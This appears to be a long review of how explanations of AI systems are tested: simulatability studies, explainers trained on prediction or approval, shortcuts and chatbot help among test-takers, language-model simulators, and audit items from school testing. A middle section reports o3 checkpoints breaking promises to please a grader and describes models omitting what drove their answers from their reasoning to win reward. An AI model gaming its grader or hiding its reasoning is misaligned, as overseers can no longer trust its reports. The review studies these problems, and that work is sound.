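The descriptions improved a great deal after training. In one test, another language model read a description and wrote new requests that the trained model ought to refuse. The model refused 36 per cent of such requests before training and 92 per cent afterwards. But a description that mentions only the most blatant requests leads to easy test questions. A second test avoided this problem by using 400 borderline requests that did not depend on the description. Before training, the descriptions made a simulator's predictions slightly worse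 than they were with no description. Afterwards, the descriptions corrected 81 per cent of the errors the simulator made without them.

Pres and colleagues note that their method only encourages explanations to cover behaviour that appears during training. A second model they tried it on refused so rarely that the judges couldn't tell a precise rule from a vague one. They recommend adding requests on both sides of each boundary. For the loan model, that would mean pairs of applicants who differ only in postcode.

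### Evidence that the explainer learns

Despite these failures, training for prediction may produce more than tricks. In another experiment, Pres and colleagues trained a model to simulate flips of named coins, each with its own bias, and to state how often each coin came up heads. They then rewarded statements that matched the model's own flips. On ten coins left out of this stage, the R² between stated and actual biases rose from .24 to .64, where 1 is a perfect match. The model could not have copied those biases from the rewarded examples.

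Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested more directly whether a model just repeats its training answers. They trained models to say how their responses would change if part of the input, such as a hint, were removed. The training answers came from tests on an earlier version of the same model. Training also changed the model's behaviour slightly, so some of those answers no longer described it. On held-out cases where the old and new behaviour differed, the explanations matched the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time in a task with hints, 82 per cent in a task about moral judgements, and 63 per cent in a task about refusals. A model that only repeated its training answers would have tended to match the old behaviour.

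This worked only when the researchers also trained the model to keep its behaviour close to the original. Without that constraint, the explanations fitted the earlier version better than the current one. If a developer trains an explainer and then lets the underlying model change, the explanations could therefore be fluent but describe the old model.

Training for self-explanation can also work on a model's internal activity. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained an explainer on descriptions of patterns inside a model, chosen because they best matched a language-model simulator's estimate of when each pattern was active. The explainer generalised to patterns it had not seen. Across these studies, scores on held-out tests have usually improved when the tests resembled the training material. These gains show that the explainer learned something, but not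 that people understand the model better, because language models made all the predictions.

### Explanations that win approval

Rewarding an explainer for people's approval is even riskier than rewarding it for the accuracy of their predictions. In Sieker and colleagues' study, explanations made faulty systems seem more competent. In Hong and Roth's experiment, people became much more confident while their accuracy rose by only two points. A developer who trains a model on approval would select for explanations that have these effects.

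*Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) describes how a model's written reasoning could earn higher scores without improving understanding. Developers often train language models against a reward model, which scores responses in place of a human judge. The reward model receives the reasoning but not what drove the answer. If a model relies on something it shouldn't have used, it can score higher by leaving this out of its reasoning than by including it. The paper proposes using a causal attribution method to give the reward model separate evidence of which parts of the input influenced the answer.

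*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared training an explainer on approval with training it on people's decisions. Volunteers read short social media posts and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. The explanations pointed out features of the text without giving a verdict. In the final experiment, 693 people made 7,455 judgements, and each saw explanations from a model trained in one of four ways.

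One model was trained to write explanations that a language-model judge preferred. People given those explanations were right an estimated 51.0 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. Another model received a higher reward when a simulator built from 21,263 earlier human decisions predicted that people would judge correctly. People given its explanations were right 63.7 per cent of the time.

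The judge's preferences help explain the first result. For AI-written posts, more than 83 per cent of the explanations it chose suggested a human author. One such post described someone as "pumped but pretty nervous too". An explanation could describe this as a neatly balanced contrast, which hints at an AI, or as informal, emotive language, which hints at a person. Both descriptions are accurate and plausible, but only the first leads to the right answer.

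This also makes the better result hard to interpret. Training rewarded any wording that led to correct judgements, so the explanations may have worked by hinting at the answer. Nobody tested whether people could judge new posts without them, and the experiment had no group without explanations. It shows that a judge's approval was a poor guide to what helped people decide, but not that people learned anything from the more useful explanations. The judge was a language model, so its approval is only indirect evidence about human raters. Shu and colleagues do cite an experiment with people (Buçinca et al., 2021), in which the design that helped people's decisions most got the least favourable ratings.

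Some researchers explicitly aim to make users agree with the AI. Shu and colleagues describe a system by Fukuchi and Yamada (2024) that predicts how a user will respond to different combinations of explanations, then shows the combination most likely to bring the user's decision close to the AI's. If this system worked perfectly, loan officers using it would accept all of the model's recommendations, including the mistaken ones.

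### Models that learn what graders want

So far, the explainer has needed no information about its grader, because training keeps whatever scores well. A language model may also learn what its grader rewards and act on it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run without safety training.

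They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's said the reverse. Both copies then attempted a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. If a model's behaviour depends on what its grader rewards, the first copy should break the promise more often.

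| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader rewards completion | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In 14 other coding evaluations, the researchers used harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions again tended to side more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership, but their behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others, and the researchers limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested.

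None of these tasks involved explaining an AI to people, so the study is evidence about graders in general. But the same kind of training could affect an explainer. If its grader checks explanations against a set of loan decisions, an explainer that aims to please the grader will describe those decisions accurately, as an honest one would. The two explainers would score differently only where the grader rewards something other than the truth, for example if raters preferred to hear that the loan model treats all postcodes alike.

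## How people can score well without learning from the explanation

Test takers can also raise their scores without relying on the explainer. Someone might predict that the loan model will refuse an applicant because she would refuse him herself, or because a chatbot gave her that prediction.

If people take a shortcut equally often with and without the explanation, the test understates what the explanation can do. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by 30 points on the questions where people rely on it, but everyone settles 80 per cent of the questions by a shortcut. The explanation can then make a difference on only a fifth of the test, so the measured gain is 6 points. In general,

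measured gain = (1 − s) × G

where s is the share of answers that both groups settle by the shortcut and G is the gain on the rest. A no-explanation baseline stops the shortcut from counting as a gain, but it can't recover the lost points.

If the explanation changes how often people take the shortcut, or how well the shortcut works, the measured gain is biased. Suppose an explanation teaches nothing but is so long that a tenth of its readers ask a chatbot for the answers and score 90 per cent. Everyone else, including the whole baseline group, scores 60. The group given the explanation averages 63, so the measured gain is three points when it should be zero.

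### Solving the task instead of predicting the AI

A person who sees a zebra in a photograph can assume that an image classifier will see one too. If there are two possible answers, the AI is right in a share A of cases, the person is right in a share q, and their mistakes are unrelated, then

share predicted correctly = A × q + (1 − A) × (1 − q)

If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time and the person 95 per cent, she predicts 86 per cent of its outputs without knowing anything about it. If the AI is wrong on half the test cases, as in Hase and Bansal's study, she scores 50 per cent.

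In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) gave 320 members of the public a related task. Participants saw a photograph with an AI's label and confidence, and judged whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap. When the label was correct, people often judged it correctly even if the heatmap largely missed the object. The correlation between people's accuracy and how well the heatmap located the object was never above .22, and was close to zero for three of the four combinations of heatmap and image set. Baer and colleagues suggest that people could simply recognise what was in the pictures. They raise the same problem with other image studies, including Colin and colleagues' experiment, which found no clear link between faithfulness and accuracy.

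An explanation can also make this shortcut work better. Some of Nguyen and colleagues' participants saw three similar training images from the class the AI had named. If the AI called a bird a lorikeet, they could compare it with real lorikeets and notice that the colours were different. They averaged 76 per cent on everyday images, against 73 per cent for people who saw one of the heatmaps. But they may have learned more about what each class looks like than about the AI. On dog breeds, which most people can't tell apart, the examples lowered accuracy to 57 per cent, from 62 per cent with no explanation.

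In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue formally that people's own knowledge affects how they predict and judge an AI's output. They distinguish tasks where people already know the right answer, such as naming an object, from tasks where they don't, such as spotting fake reviews. When people know the right answer, it influences their guess about the AI's output, though an explanation derived only from the AI can still improve that guess. But once people can see the output, such an explanation can't help them judge whether the output is correct unless they have some knowledge of the task.

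In one example, an alien who knows no human language sees that an AI relied on the word "basketball" to file an article under sport. The alien can learn that the AI connects the string of symbols with the category, but not whether the connection makes sense. The proof assumes that an explanation contains no information the AI could have used to improve its own answer. If that assumption is right, a test in which people look for the AI's mistakes always partly measures what they knew beforehand.

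In an accompanying experiment, 242 people used a person's age and education to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000. They could also see an AI's prediction and which of the two facts it had relied on. Among the 70 people who saw the facts by name and held the expected views about income, agreement with the AI was between 84 and 91 per cent when its prediction fitted those views and between 22 and 25 per cent when it didn't. The explanation affected agreement much less. When the predictions were the same and fitted people's views, agreement was 91 per cent if the AI had relied on education and 84 per cent if it had relied on age.

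To remove this influence, the researchers showed another group the same facts labelled "feature A" and "feature B". Average agreement with the AI rose from 54 to 71 per cent, because people without views of their own mostly followed it. A prediction test hides the AI's output, so people who can't use what they know would have to rely on the explanation. The disadvantage of these labels is that an explanation might help loan officers partly because they can connect it with what they know about lending.

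### Repeating the AI's earlier answer

In counterfactual simulation, people already know the AI's answer to the original question. If most changes make no difference to the AI, repeating that answer works well. Hong and Roth call this anchoring and measure it as the share of predictions that match the AI's original answer:

anchoring = (number of predictions where ŷ = a)/(number of predictions)

Here a is the AI's answer to the original question and ŷ is the predicted answer to the changed one.

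Some of their 28 participants wrote that they expected the same answer because the two questions were similar. The instructions had listed this as a typical way to reason. But Hong and Roth don't report how often participants did this. They calculated anchoring only for their language-model simulators, and they report only how much it changed between the two rounds. With GPT-4's explanations, the stronger simulator's anchoring fell by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the kind of question and explanation. When GPT-4's original answer was wrong, anchoring fell by 20 to 30 points on questions written by language models and by 1 to 15 points on edited questions.

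Hong and Roth treat these falls as a benefit of explanations. But repeating the first answer is often correct. In their full data, someone who always repeated it would be right 54 per cent of the time, averaged over the seven kinds of question. Participants scored 61 per cent before they saw any explanations, so they were probably doing more than repeating, although they answered only a sample of the questions.

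Scoring the changed and unchanged cases separately exposes the shortcut. A person who always repeats the first answer gets every unchanged case right and every changed case wrong. If an explanation only makes people switch answers more often, their scores will rise on the changed cases and fall on the unchanged ones.

### Learning from feedback

Training trials usually end with the AI's actual output, so people can learn from the examples alone. After seeing ten loan applications and the model's decisions, many people would notice that the model refuses low earners, whether or not they had seen a chart. The wine study controlled for this by giving the no-explanation group the same training cases and feedback.

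How much people learn from feedback alone depends on how easy the pattern is to spot. In Baer and colleagues' study, all four groups saw the AI's classification after each of the twenty training trials. Average accuracy rose clearly above chance only in the group with fully faithful heatmaps, by the seventh trial. Feedback evidently wasn't enough for the other groups to learn the pattern, although the misplaced heatmaps may have distracted them from it.

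The two sources of learning can also depend on each other. The heatmaps showed people where to look, but people could learn which class a peak or a valley belonged to only from feedback. The higher scores with faithful heatmaps therefore came from combining the heatmaps with feedback, and the same heatmaps might not help anyone in a workplace where the AI's outputs don't appear alongside them.

### Reacting to the display

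People can respond to how an explanation looks without using its information about the AI. Nguyen and colleagues tested for this with a heatmap from a separate program, which marks the most eye-catching object in a picture without using the classifier. On everyday images, people who saw this heatmap scored 72.1 per cent and people who saw a real attribution heatmap scored 72.6 per cent, so the real heatmap's information about the classifier apparently added little.

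The map that did not depend on the classifier also made people reject the AI's labels more often, which raised their scores on images the AI had got wrong. The AI had mislabelled two thirds of the pool, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67 per cent, which is higher than any group scored on the dog images. A display that makes people suspicious can therefore look helpful in a test with many AI mistakes and harmful in one with few.

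Some people may pay attention only to the display. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, the heatmap alone couldn't reveal the class, but 23 of the 200 participants described only the heatmap when asked what pattern the AI used.

### Help from chatbots and automated agents

Most of these experiments recruit people online, where nobody can see whether participants answer for themselves. The best evidence on how often they get help comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with 712,930 submissions to studies on Prolific, the site that supplied participants for the wine study. The users had used ChatGPT for 1.0 per cent of the submissions. About 68 per cent of them had done this at least once, but 21 people accounted for 64 per cent of the cases. In slightly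 more than half of the cases, they used it for ratings, choices or exact answers, the format of most prediction tests.

The true rate on Prolific could be higher, because the researchers didn't see conversations with other chatbots, or lower, because they studied only regular ChatGPT users. The rate also varies greatly between sites. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, and suspected 8 per cent of participants on Prolific and 84 per cent on Mechanical Turk of using a language model for written answers.

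Automated agents, which complete a study with no person involved, seem rare too. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 recruitment companies, but 16 per cent of 400 from MTurk. The study's lead author thinks most of these came from old-fashioned scripts, because they did worse than people, while chatbots did better. Prolific paid for the study and built the detector, which outside researchers can't check.

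Agents may become more common as they get cheaper. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine agents take a survey that 3,242 people had completed. Three of the agents ran on the researchers' computer for the price of electricity. Written answers distinguished agents from people better than timing or ratings. But in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that programs for detecting machine-written text did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole respondent.

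| Detection method | Result | Known errors |
|---|---|---|
| Logging copied and pasted text (Xu and Malkin) | Flagged 8% on Prolific and 84% on MTurk, together with self-reports | Misses retyped answers, and can flag people who write in another program |
| Asking participants (Xu and Malkin) | 39% on MTurk admitted using AI | Nobody on Prolific admitted it, including those whose pasting looked suspicious |
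| Counting switches to other windows (Xu and Malkin) | Matched the other signs for 80% of people | Many false alarms and many misses |
| Prolific's own detector (Retraction Watch) | Caught 125 of 125 agent runs | No false alarms among 124 people |
| reCAPTCHA, a common bot check (Rilla and colleagues) | Caught two of the nine agents every time | Never caught three of the others, and caught the remaining four only some of the time |

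A detector that wrongly flags one person in a hundred has a 29 per cent chance of making no mistakes among 124 people, so a perfect record in a small trial does not rule out false positives. Some or all of the few responses flagged outside MTurk may therefore have come from real participants.

If helpers answer the same way for both groups, they shrink the gain according to the formula for shared shortcuts. With 1 per cent of answers affected, a gain of 20 points becomes 19.8. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which assistance on 10 per cent of responses reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, which matches the formula. They also cite another simulation that projected an inflated result.

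In a test of explanations, participants can inflate the measured gain by pasting the explanation into a chatbot. Hong and Roth's participants gained 2 points from explanations, while their stronger simulator gained about 15. If a tenth of the participants' answers had come from a similar model, the measured gain would have been .9 × 2 + .1 × 15, or 3.3 points, without anyone understanding the AI better. At the rates of chatbot use found on Prolific, this would hardly matter, but on MTurk it could account for most of the measured gain.

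### Too little effort

Careless participants cause the opposite error, because they score below what they understand or could have learned. An officer who knows all three of the loan model's rules but clicks at random will get about half the decisions right. If a fifth of each group clicks at random, a gain of 20 points shrinks to 16. The gain shrinks further if a difficult explanation makes more people give up.

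People who use outside help may also make little effort. Of the participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using a language model, 67 per cent correctly answered a multiple-choice question about what they had just read, compared with 91 per cent of the others. All the chatbots the researchers tried answered it correctly. Perhaps the suspected participants pasted in their written answers and clicked through the rest. In a test of explanations, someone who did this could submit a good account of the AI's rule and still score badly on predictions. When the researchers blocked pasting on MTurk, 29 per cent of participants gave irrelevant or one-word replies.

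Nguyen and colleagues screened for effort with ten questions that had obvious answers. For everyday images, they kept only people who got all ten right. This removes careless participants but also some careful ones, since a person with a 97 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would fail the screen about a quarter of the time. It could also bias a comparison if one kind of explanation made the obvious questions harder, because the screen would remove more people from that group.

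Baer and colleagues checked that people understood the instructions but couldn't verify how hard they tried afterwards. Half of the participants finished within about twelve minutes, although the researchers had allowed twenty. Some of those who scored near chance with fully faithful heatmaps may have been able to learn the pattern but not tried. If so, the group's average of .690 understates how much people can learn from the heatmaps.

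## Language models as substitutes for human test takers

Researchers treat a participant's answers as contaminated if the participant gave the test questions to a chatbot. But many researchers now deliberately give the whole test to a language model and report how well the model predicts the behavior of the AI being asked about.

Researchers substitute language models for human test takers mainly to reduce cost. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran 24,560 versions of a prediction test with a language-model simulator for about $7. At twenty predictions per version, the simulator made roughly 490,000 predictions, compared with about 24,000 by the 335 people in the wine study. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) note that experts such as doctors are hard to recruit, so a simulator could help researchers improve an explanation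 before they take up an expert's time. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar case for using simulators on early drafts, since user studies are too slow and expensive to repeat after every change. Training depends on simulators even more, because no panel of people could score every explanation in a training run like Hase and Potts's.

### How ConSim works

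ConSim tests concept-based explanations of programs that classify text. One such program reads a short biography and names the person's occupation. An explanation method describes each concept it finds inside the classifier, for instance with the five words that activate it most. The simulator then takes a test in three phases:

1. It reads a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter most for each occupation.
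2. It sees example biographies with the classifier's outputs, sometimes along with the concepts that mattered in each.
3. It predicts the classifier's outputs on new biographies, without explanations.

Some versions leave out the examples, and baseline versions leave out the concepts. Scores on different datasets aren't comparable, so Poché and colleagues counted how often each method beat each of the others under the same conditions. In the main experiment, two of the five methods ranked below giving no explanation. The methods ranked in nearly the same order with three simulators, one from OpenAI and two from Google. But a win by one correct answer counts as much as a win by ten, so the ranking doesn't show how much the best method helped.

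When the simulator was given the names of the occupations, explanations made no detectable difference to its scores. The researchers suspected that it was inferring the occupation from the biography without using the concepts. They therefore ran other versions with anonymous labels, in which "Surgeon" became "Class_0", and found that explanations clearly raised the scores.

### High scores with no information about the classifier

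In September 2026, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues examined both kinds of test more closely in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They broadly reproduced the ConSim ranking, then added feature attributions, written rationales, more datasets and four other simulators. They chose the test items so that the classifier was wrong on half of them.

In one baseline, the simulator saw only the task description and the class names. It had no examples, no outputs from the classifier and no explanations, yet it scored above .7 on several datasets. Solving the task correctly can't account for this. If c is the share of outputs it predicts when the classifier is right, and e the share when the classifier is wrong, then

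score = .5 × c + .5 × e

A simulator that always gives the true answer matches all of the classifier's correct answers (c = 1) and none of its errors (e = 0), so it scores .5. To score .7, a simulator with c = 1 must match 40 per cent of the classifier's errors, and one with c = .9 must match half of them.

The simulators must therefore have made many of the same mistakes as the classifiers, without having seen any of those mistakes. Some texts are probably ambiguous or mislabeled, so most readers would give the same "wrong" answer to them. Language models may also share habits because they learn from similar text. If so, a simulator has an advantage that people lack, and a no-explanation baseline measured with a simulator could be higher than one measured with people.

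Adding explanations changed few of the predictions. Explanations gave small gains with three of the four simulators, but the pattern reversed with the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. In one test, the simulator had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One explanation method described the main concept for dentists with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry". Another gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as a sign that someone was not a dentist. The first seems far more useful, but the average score was .712 with either.

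Poché and colleagues propose that simulators rely mostly on prior knowledge of the task. They acknowledge that their evidence doesn't prove the simulators didn't use the explanations, which may have contained little new information. Explanations helped most clearly on a dataset of emotions with labels as similar as "anger" and "annoyance", where simulators did worse without help. This fits the proposal, but it would also happen if explanations were useful only on hard tasks.

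Better instructions may not solve the problem. Hase and Potts warned their simulator against assuming that the model answers correctly. But when Poché and colleagues explicitly told simulators to imitate the classifier, scores generally fell.

### An explanation that only names the class

Anonymous labels stop a simulator from answering "surgeon" directly, but they create another shortcut. Poché and colleagues demonstrated this with a baseline they call classes-as-concepts, whose only concepts are the class names. When the classifier outputs "Class_0", the explanation lists "surgeon" as an important concept. The simulator learns from this what the label means, so it can go back to predicting occupations from biographies.

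This baseline beat every real concept method in the anonymous tests. It gives the class names, which anyone using the classifier would already know, but doesn't describe how the classifier recognises a surgeon. The names help only because the test hid them, so the higher score is construct-irrelevant variance. This leak is also harder to catch than those LAS is designed to detect, because the explanation reveals what the labels mean rather than the answer to any one test question. Hiding the class names in the explanations as well would not fully solve the problem, since words like "scalpel" and "operating theatre" also identify surgeons.

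The same could happen with people. If an explanation in the wine study had revealed which neutral label meant good wine, participants could have used their own ideas about wine again.

Poché and colleagues recommend that researchers who use simulators should:

- include extra cases in which the AI is wrong, because these depend more on the particular AI
- include a baseline that leaks the labels, such as classes-as-concepts
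- use several simulators, report each one's results separately and prefer more capable ones
- repeat the test enough times for stable estimates, and report the size of effects as well as their statistical significance
- choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't easily solve from what it already knows

The leaking baseline is the most useful of these, because it takes almost no effort and immediately shows whether a ranking can be trusted. Using several simulators gives less protection than it seems to, because three of the four agreed on about 85 per cent of their predictions. A result that holds for all three may therefore reflect a tendency they share.

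All four simulators were small, with at most 15 billion adjustable values, and did not reason before answering. The results might not hold for larger ones. But the first ConSim study used commercial models and also found no benefit from explanations when the class names were visible.

### Weak and strong simulators

How much explanations improve prediction accuracy can depend heavily on which model does the predicting. In Hong and Roth's experiment with GPT-4's yes-or-no answers, which also included explanations from two other models, explanations raised accuracy by about .30 for GPT-3.5 and by about .15 for GPT-4.1, the stronger simulator. They suggest that GPT-4.1 had less to gain because it already predicted well without explanations.

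The scoring accounts for much of the difference, because declining to guess counted as wrong. These are the results for GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, on changed questions that GPT-4 had written:

| Simulator | Explanation shown | Questions attempted | Right when it guessed | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | No | 57% | 84% | 48% |
| Weaker | Yes | 91% | 88% | 81% |
| Stronger | No | 77% | 86% | 66% |
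| Stronger | Yes | 92% | 88% | 81% |

With the explanation, the two simulators did equally well. Without it, the weaker one declined to guess far more often than the stronger one, though it was almost as accurate when it did guess. If both had answered the declined questions by coin toss, the weaker simulator's gain would have been 16 points instead of 33, and the stronger one's 7 instead of 15. So around half of each gain came from the simulator answering questions it would have declined without the explanation.

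Using a different simulator can change the size of a gain without changing how the kinds of explanation rank. In their later study of questions about Wikipedia passages, Hong and Roth repeated part of the test with a second simulator. Step-by-step reasoning was again the most helpful kind of explanation, but the gain for Llama fell from 24.0 to 17.9 points.

Whether an explanation helps at all can also depend on the simulator. One mistake covered by *Would this change your answer?*, published in August 2026, was a model misstating the range of a function called randomNum(max, min). It did so in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b". Five simulators, ranging from the fairly small Gemma-3-12B to the much more capable Claude Opus 4.8, had to predict whether changes like this would make a difference.

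The researchers had trained some models to explain such behaviour. The trained explanations helped the weakest simulators and made the strongest ones less accurate. They named specific changes with confidence and were often wrong. A simple case shows how one explanation can do both. If a simulator goes along with an explanation on every question, then

gain = r − b

where r is how often the explanation points to the right answer and b is the simulator's accuracy without it. An explanation that is right 70 per cent of the time adds 10 points for a simulator that would have scored 60, and costs 10 points for one that would have scored 80. A study with only one of these simulators would report either that the explanation works or that it does harm. To predict its effect on loan officers, a bank would need to know how well they do without it and how readily they would overrule it.

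### Do models' explanations of themselves help?

In the August study, the untrained models' explanations didn't help any of the five simulators. But earlier in 2026, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, found that explanations from all 18 models tested made those models' behaviour easier to predict.

Their questions were more structured. For example, a model might predict whether a patient had heart disease from a list of facts such as age, sex and type of chest pain. The changed version was another case from the same dataset that differed in at most two facts. The team built 7,000 such pairs from seven datasets and averaged the results of five simulators.

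The August study suggests the difference in tasks as the reason, and this difference probably explains a good deal. When an input consists of eight or ten facts, an explanation can mention most of those that matter. A long conversation contains far more that could matter, and an explanation may omit the detail that the researchers later change. The benefit also varied widely within the earlier study. Explanations corrected 43 per cent of the simulators' errors on diabetes cases but only 6 per cent on moral dilemmas.

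The baselines also differed. Without an explanation, the simulator received only the model's one-word answer for the medical questions, but the model's whole response in the August study. That response may already have contained much of what an explanation would add.

Simulator strength is a less likely cause, even though Mayne and colleagues didn't use the most capable models available. In the August study, untrained models' explanations helped neither weak nor strong simulators. Which models were being explained doesn't seem decisive either, because the earlier study found gains even for very small models.

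To test whether the benefit came from a model's knowledge of itself, Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations corrected between 30 and 36 per cent of errors, depending on the model family, and the substitutes corrected between 28 and 33 per cent. Mayne and colleagues conclude from this consistent difference that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the substitutes delivered roughly nine tenths of the benefit, so, as with Llama's reasoning about Wikipedia passages, most of what simulators learned was not specific to the model being explained.

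Averages also hide some badly misleading explanations. In about 6 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five simulators predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

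### What a simulator's score says about people

A simulator might rank explanations in the same order as people do but gain less from them and fail different questions. Agreement on rankings, on gains and on errors each needs separate evidence, and there isn't much of it.

The most favourable result on individual answers comes from Chen and colleagues, who gave people and simulators the same explanations and changed questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

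| Task | Two people | A person and GPT-4 | A person and GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions | .50 | .49 | .34 |
| Which of two replies people would prefer | .27 | .30 | .06 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, while GPT-3 did not. On the second task, though, people agreed with each other so little that matching their level of agreement is a low standard. People also had to follow the explanation's logic instead of their own expectations, so the result shows that GPT-4 interprets explanations much as people do, but not that it forms the same expectations of an AI.

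Hong and Roth asked people what they actually expected, and agreement was lower. With explanations, people and the weaker simulator gave the same answer 59 per cent of the time, about what they would if their mistakes were unrelated. People were right 63 per cent of the time, and in the full data this simulator was right about 86 per cent of the time when it guessed, so chance agreement would be .63 × .86 + .37 × .14, or 59 per cent. The simulator was evidently a poor guide to which questions people would get wrong. Agreement ranged from 82 per cent on questions with added context to 30 per cent on those with a reversed premise.

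The simulators were also poor predictors of how much explanations would help people. Explanations raised people's scores by 2 points and the two simulators' scores by about 30 and 15. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, since people had to answer every question. But on the changed questions written by GPT-4, both simulators reached 81 per cent with explanations, while people, who answered only a sample of these questions, reached 47. GPT-4 may have written questions that were easier for other language models than for people.

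The evidence on rankings is somewhat better. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues repeated an experiment by Celar and Byrne with seven language models in place of the people who had rated and used explanations of an app's decisions. The app judged whether a driver was over the alcohol limit or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe, and its explanations gave either a cause of the decision or a change that would have reversed it. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions about how the two kinds of explanation compared, though how closely depended on the model and on whether it had access to its own earlier answers. This is encouraging for researchers who only want to choose between two explanations, but it is one experiment, and much of it concerned ratings.

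Nobody has made the same check for ConSim, and Poché and colleagues concede that there is no proof people would produce a similar ranking. Their ranking might well differ, because a simulator has every example available while it answers and can use thirty concepts as easily as three, whereas a loan officer would forget most of the thirty.

More capable simulators may not answer more like people do. In Hong and Roth's data, the stronger simulator matched people's answers 57 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the weaker one. A strong simulator is the better choice for finding out whether an explanation contains useful information, but a bank would still have to test loan officers to learn whether they can use that information.

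## Test designs that reveal inflated scores

Giving people a second test they could not have prepared for can show whether a higher score reflects better understanding. Most research on score inflation in schools uses this method, comparing a high-stakes test with a separate audit test. Koretz and Béguin describe several problems with the method. Often no suitable audit test exists. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, the usual choice in the United States, is given in only three grades and not every year. The two tests usually report scores on different scales, schools may exempt different pupils from each, and pupils may not try as hard on a test that doesn't count.

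Koretz and Béguin propose a self-monitoring assessment, a high-stakes test with the audit built in. Most of its questions are the usual ones, but a few are audit items, which are novel enough that preparing for the usual questions doesn't help with them. Everyone answers both kinds in one sitting and with the same reason to try, so low effort is less likely to explain a gap between the scores on each.

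### Content and style

A content audit item covers something relevant to the target that the ordinary questions leave out. If a test on the invented loan model has only income and debt cases, a postcode case would be a content audit item. It would reveal reallocation, because an explanation that covers only the tested rules wouldn't help people answer it.

A style audit item tests familiar material in an unfamiliar form, which reveals coaching. For pupils who have memorised the usual whole-number answers to Pythagoras questions, the item might allow a calculator and have an answer that isn't a whole number. For the loan model, it might describe the applicant in a letter instead of on the usual form.

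A question's style can affect scores even when the content stays the same. Koretz and Béguin cite a study of questions from the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools. Questions that resembled others in both mathematics and style were generally easier than questions that shared only the mathematics.

Testers have to define the target before they can write audit items. Koretz and Béguin criticise an official panel on using the National Assessment to check state tests. The panel decided that any growth on the National Assessment should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, partly because the two tests used different formats. But if a state wants to know whether its pupils can do mathematics, the format shouldn't matter, and a gain that disappears when the format changes is a reason for concern.

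The next step is to look for patterns in past tests, scoring guides and preparation books. The tester can easily spot repetition by comparing several years' tests. Omissions are harder to find, because the tester has to keep in mind everything the test could have covered.

### When to add the audit items

Testing programmes compare one year with the next by repeating some questions, known as linking items. If more pupils get these right, the programme concludes that pupils have improved. But preparation can make the linking items easier too, and the programme then builds the inflation into its scale. How well audit items can correct for this depends on when testers introduce them. Koretz and Béguin describe five designs:

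| When the audit items appear | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| From the first year, unchanged | All items start on one scale, before anyone has prepared | Nobody knows yet which patterns teachers will exploit, and the audit items may become familiar |
| From the first year, in several sets used in turn | Teachers can't easily prepare for the next set | The sets must differ in their incidental features |
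| After two or more years | Designers can first study past tests and preparation books | The audit can't measure inflation that has already happened |
| Some from the first year and others later | The early items connect the later ones to the original scale | The audit takes up more of the test |
| Later, with pupils elsewhere also taking both kinds of item | Testers can put all the items on one scale at any time | It costs more, and the other pupils may have a different curriculum or little reason to try |

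If testers add audit items late, a lower score on them may only mean that the items are harder. But they can still check whether the gap is wider in schools that probably did more test preparation. Koretz and Béguin describe an earlier study in Kentucky that compared new questions with reused ones. In three of four mathematics comparisons, the new questions were modestly harder, relative to the reused ones, for pupils in schools with larger score gains. There was no such pattern in reading.

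### Three trials in New York

Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) tried audit items in New York State's fourth-, seventh- and eighth-grade mathematics tests (*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*). Comparisons with the National Assessment had already shown severe score inflation there, so the researchers could check whether the audit items would detect it.

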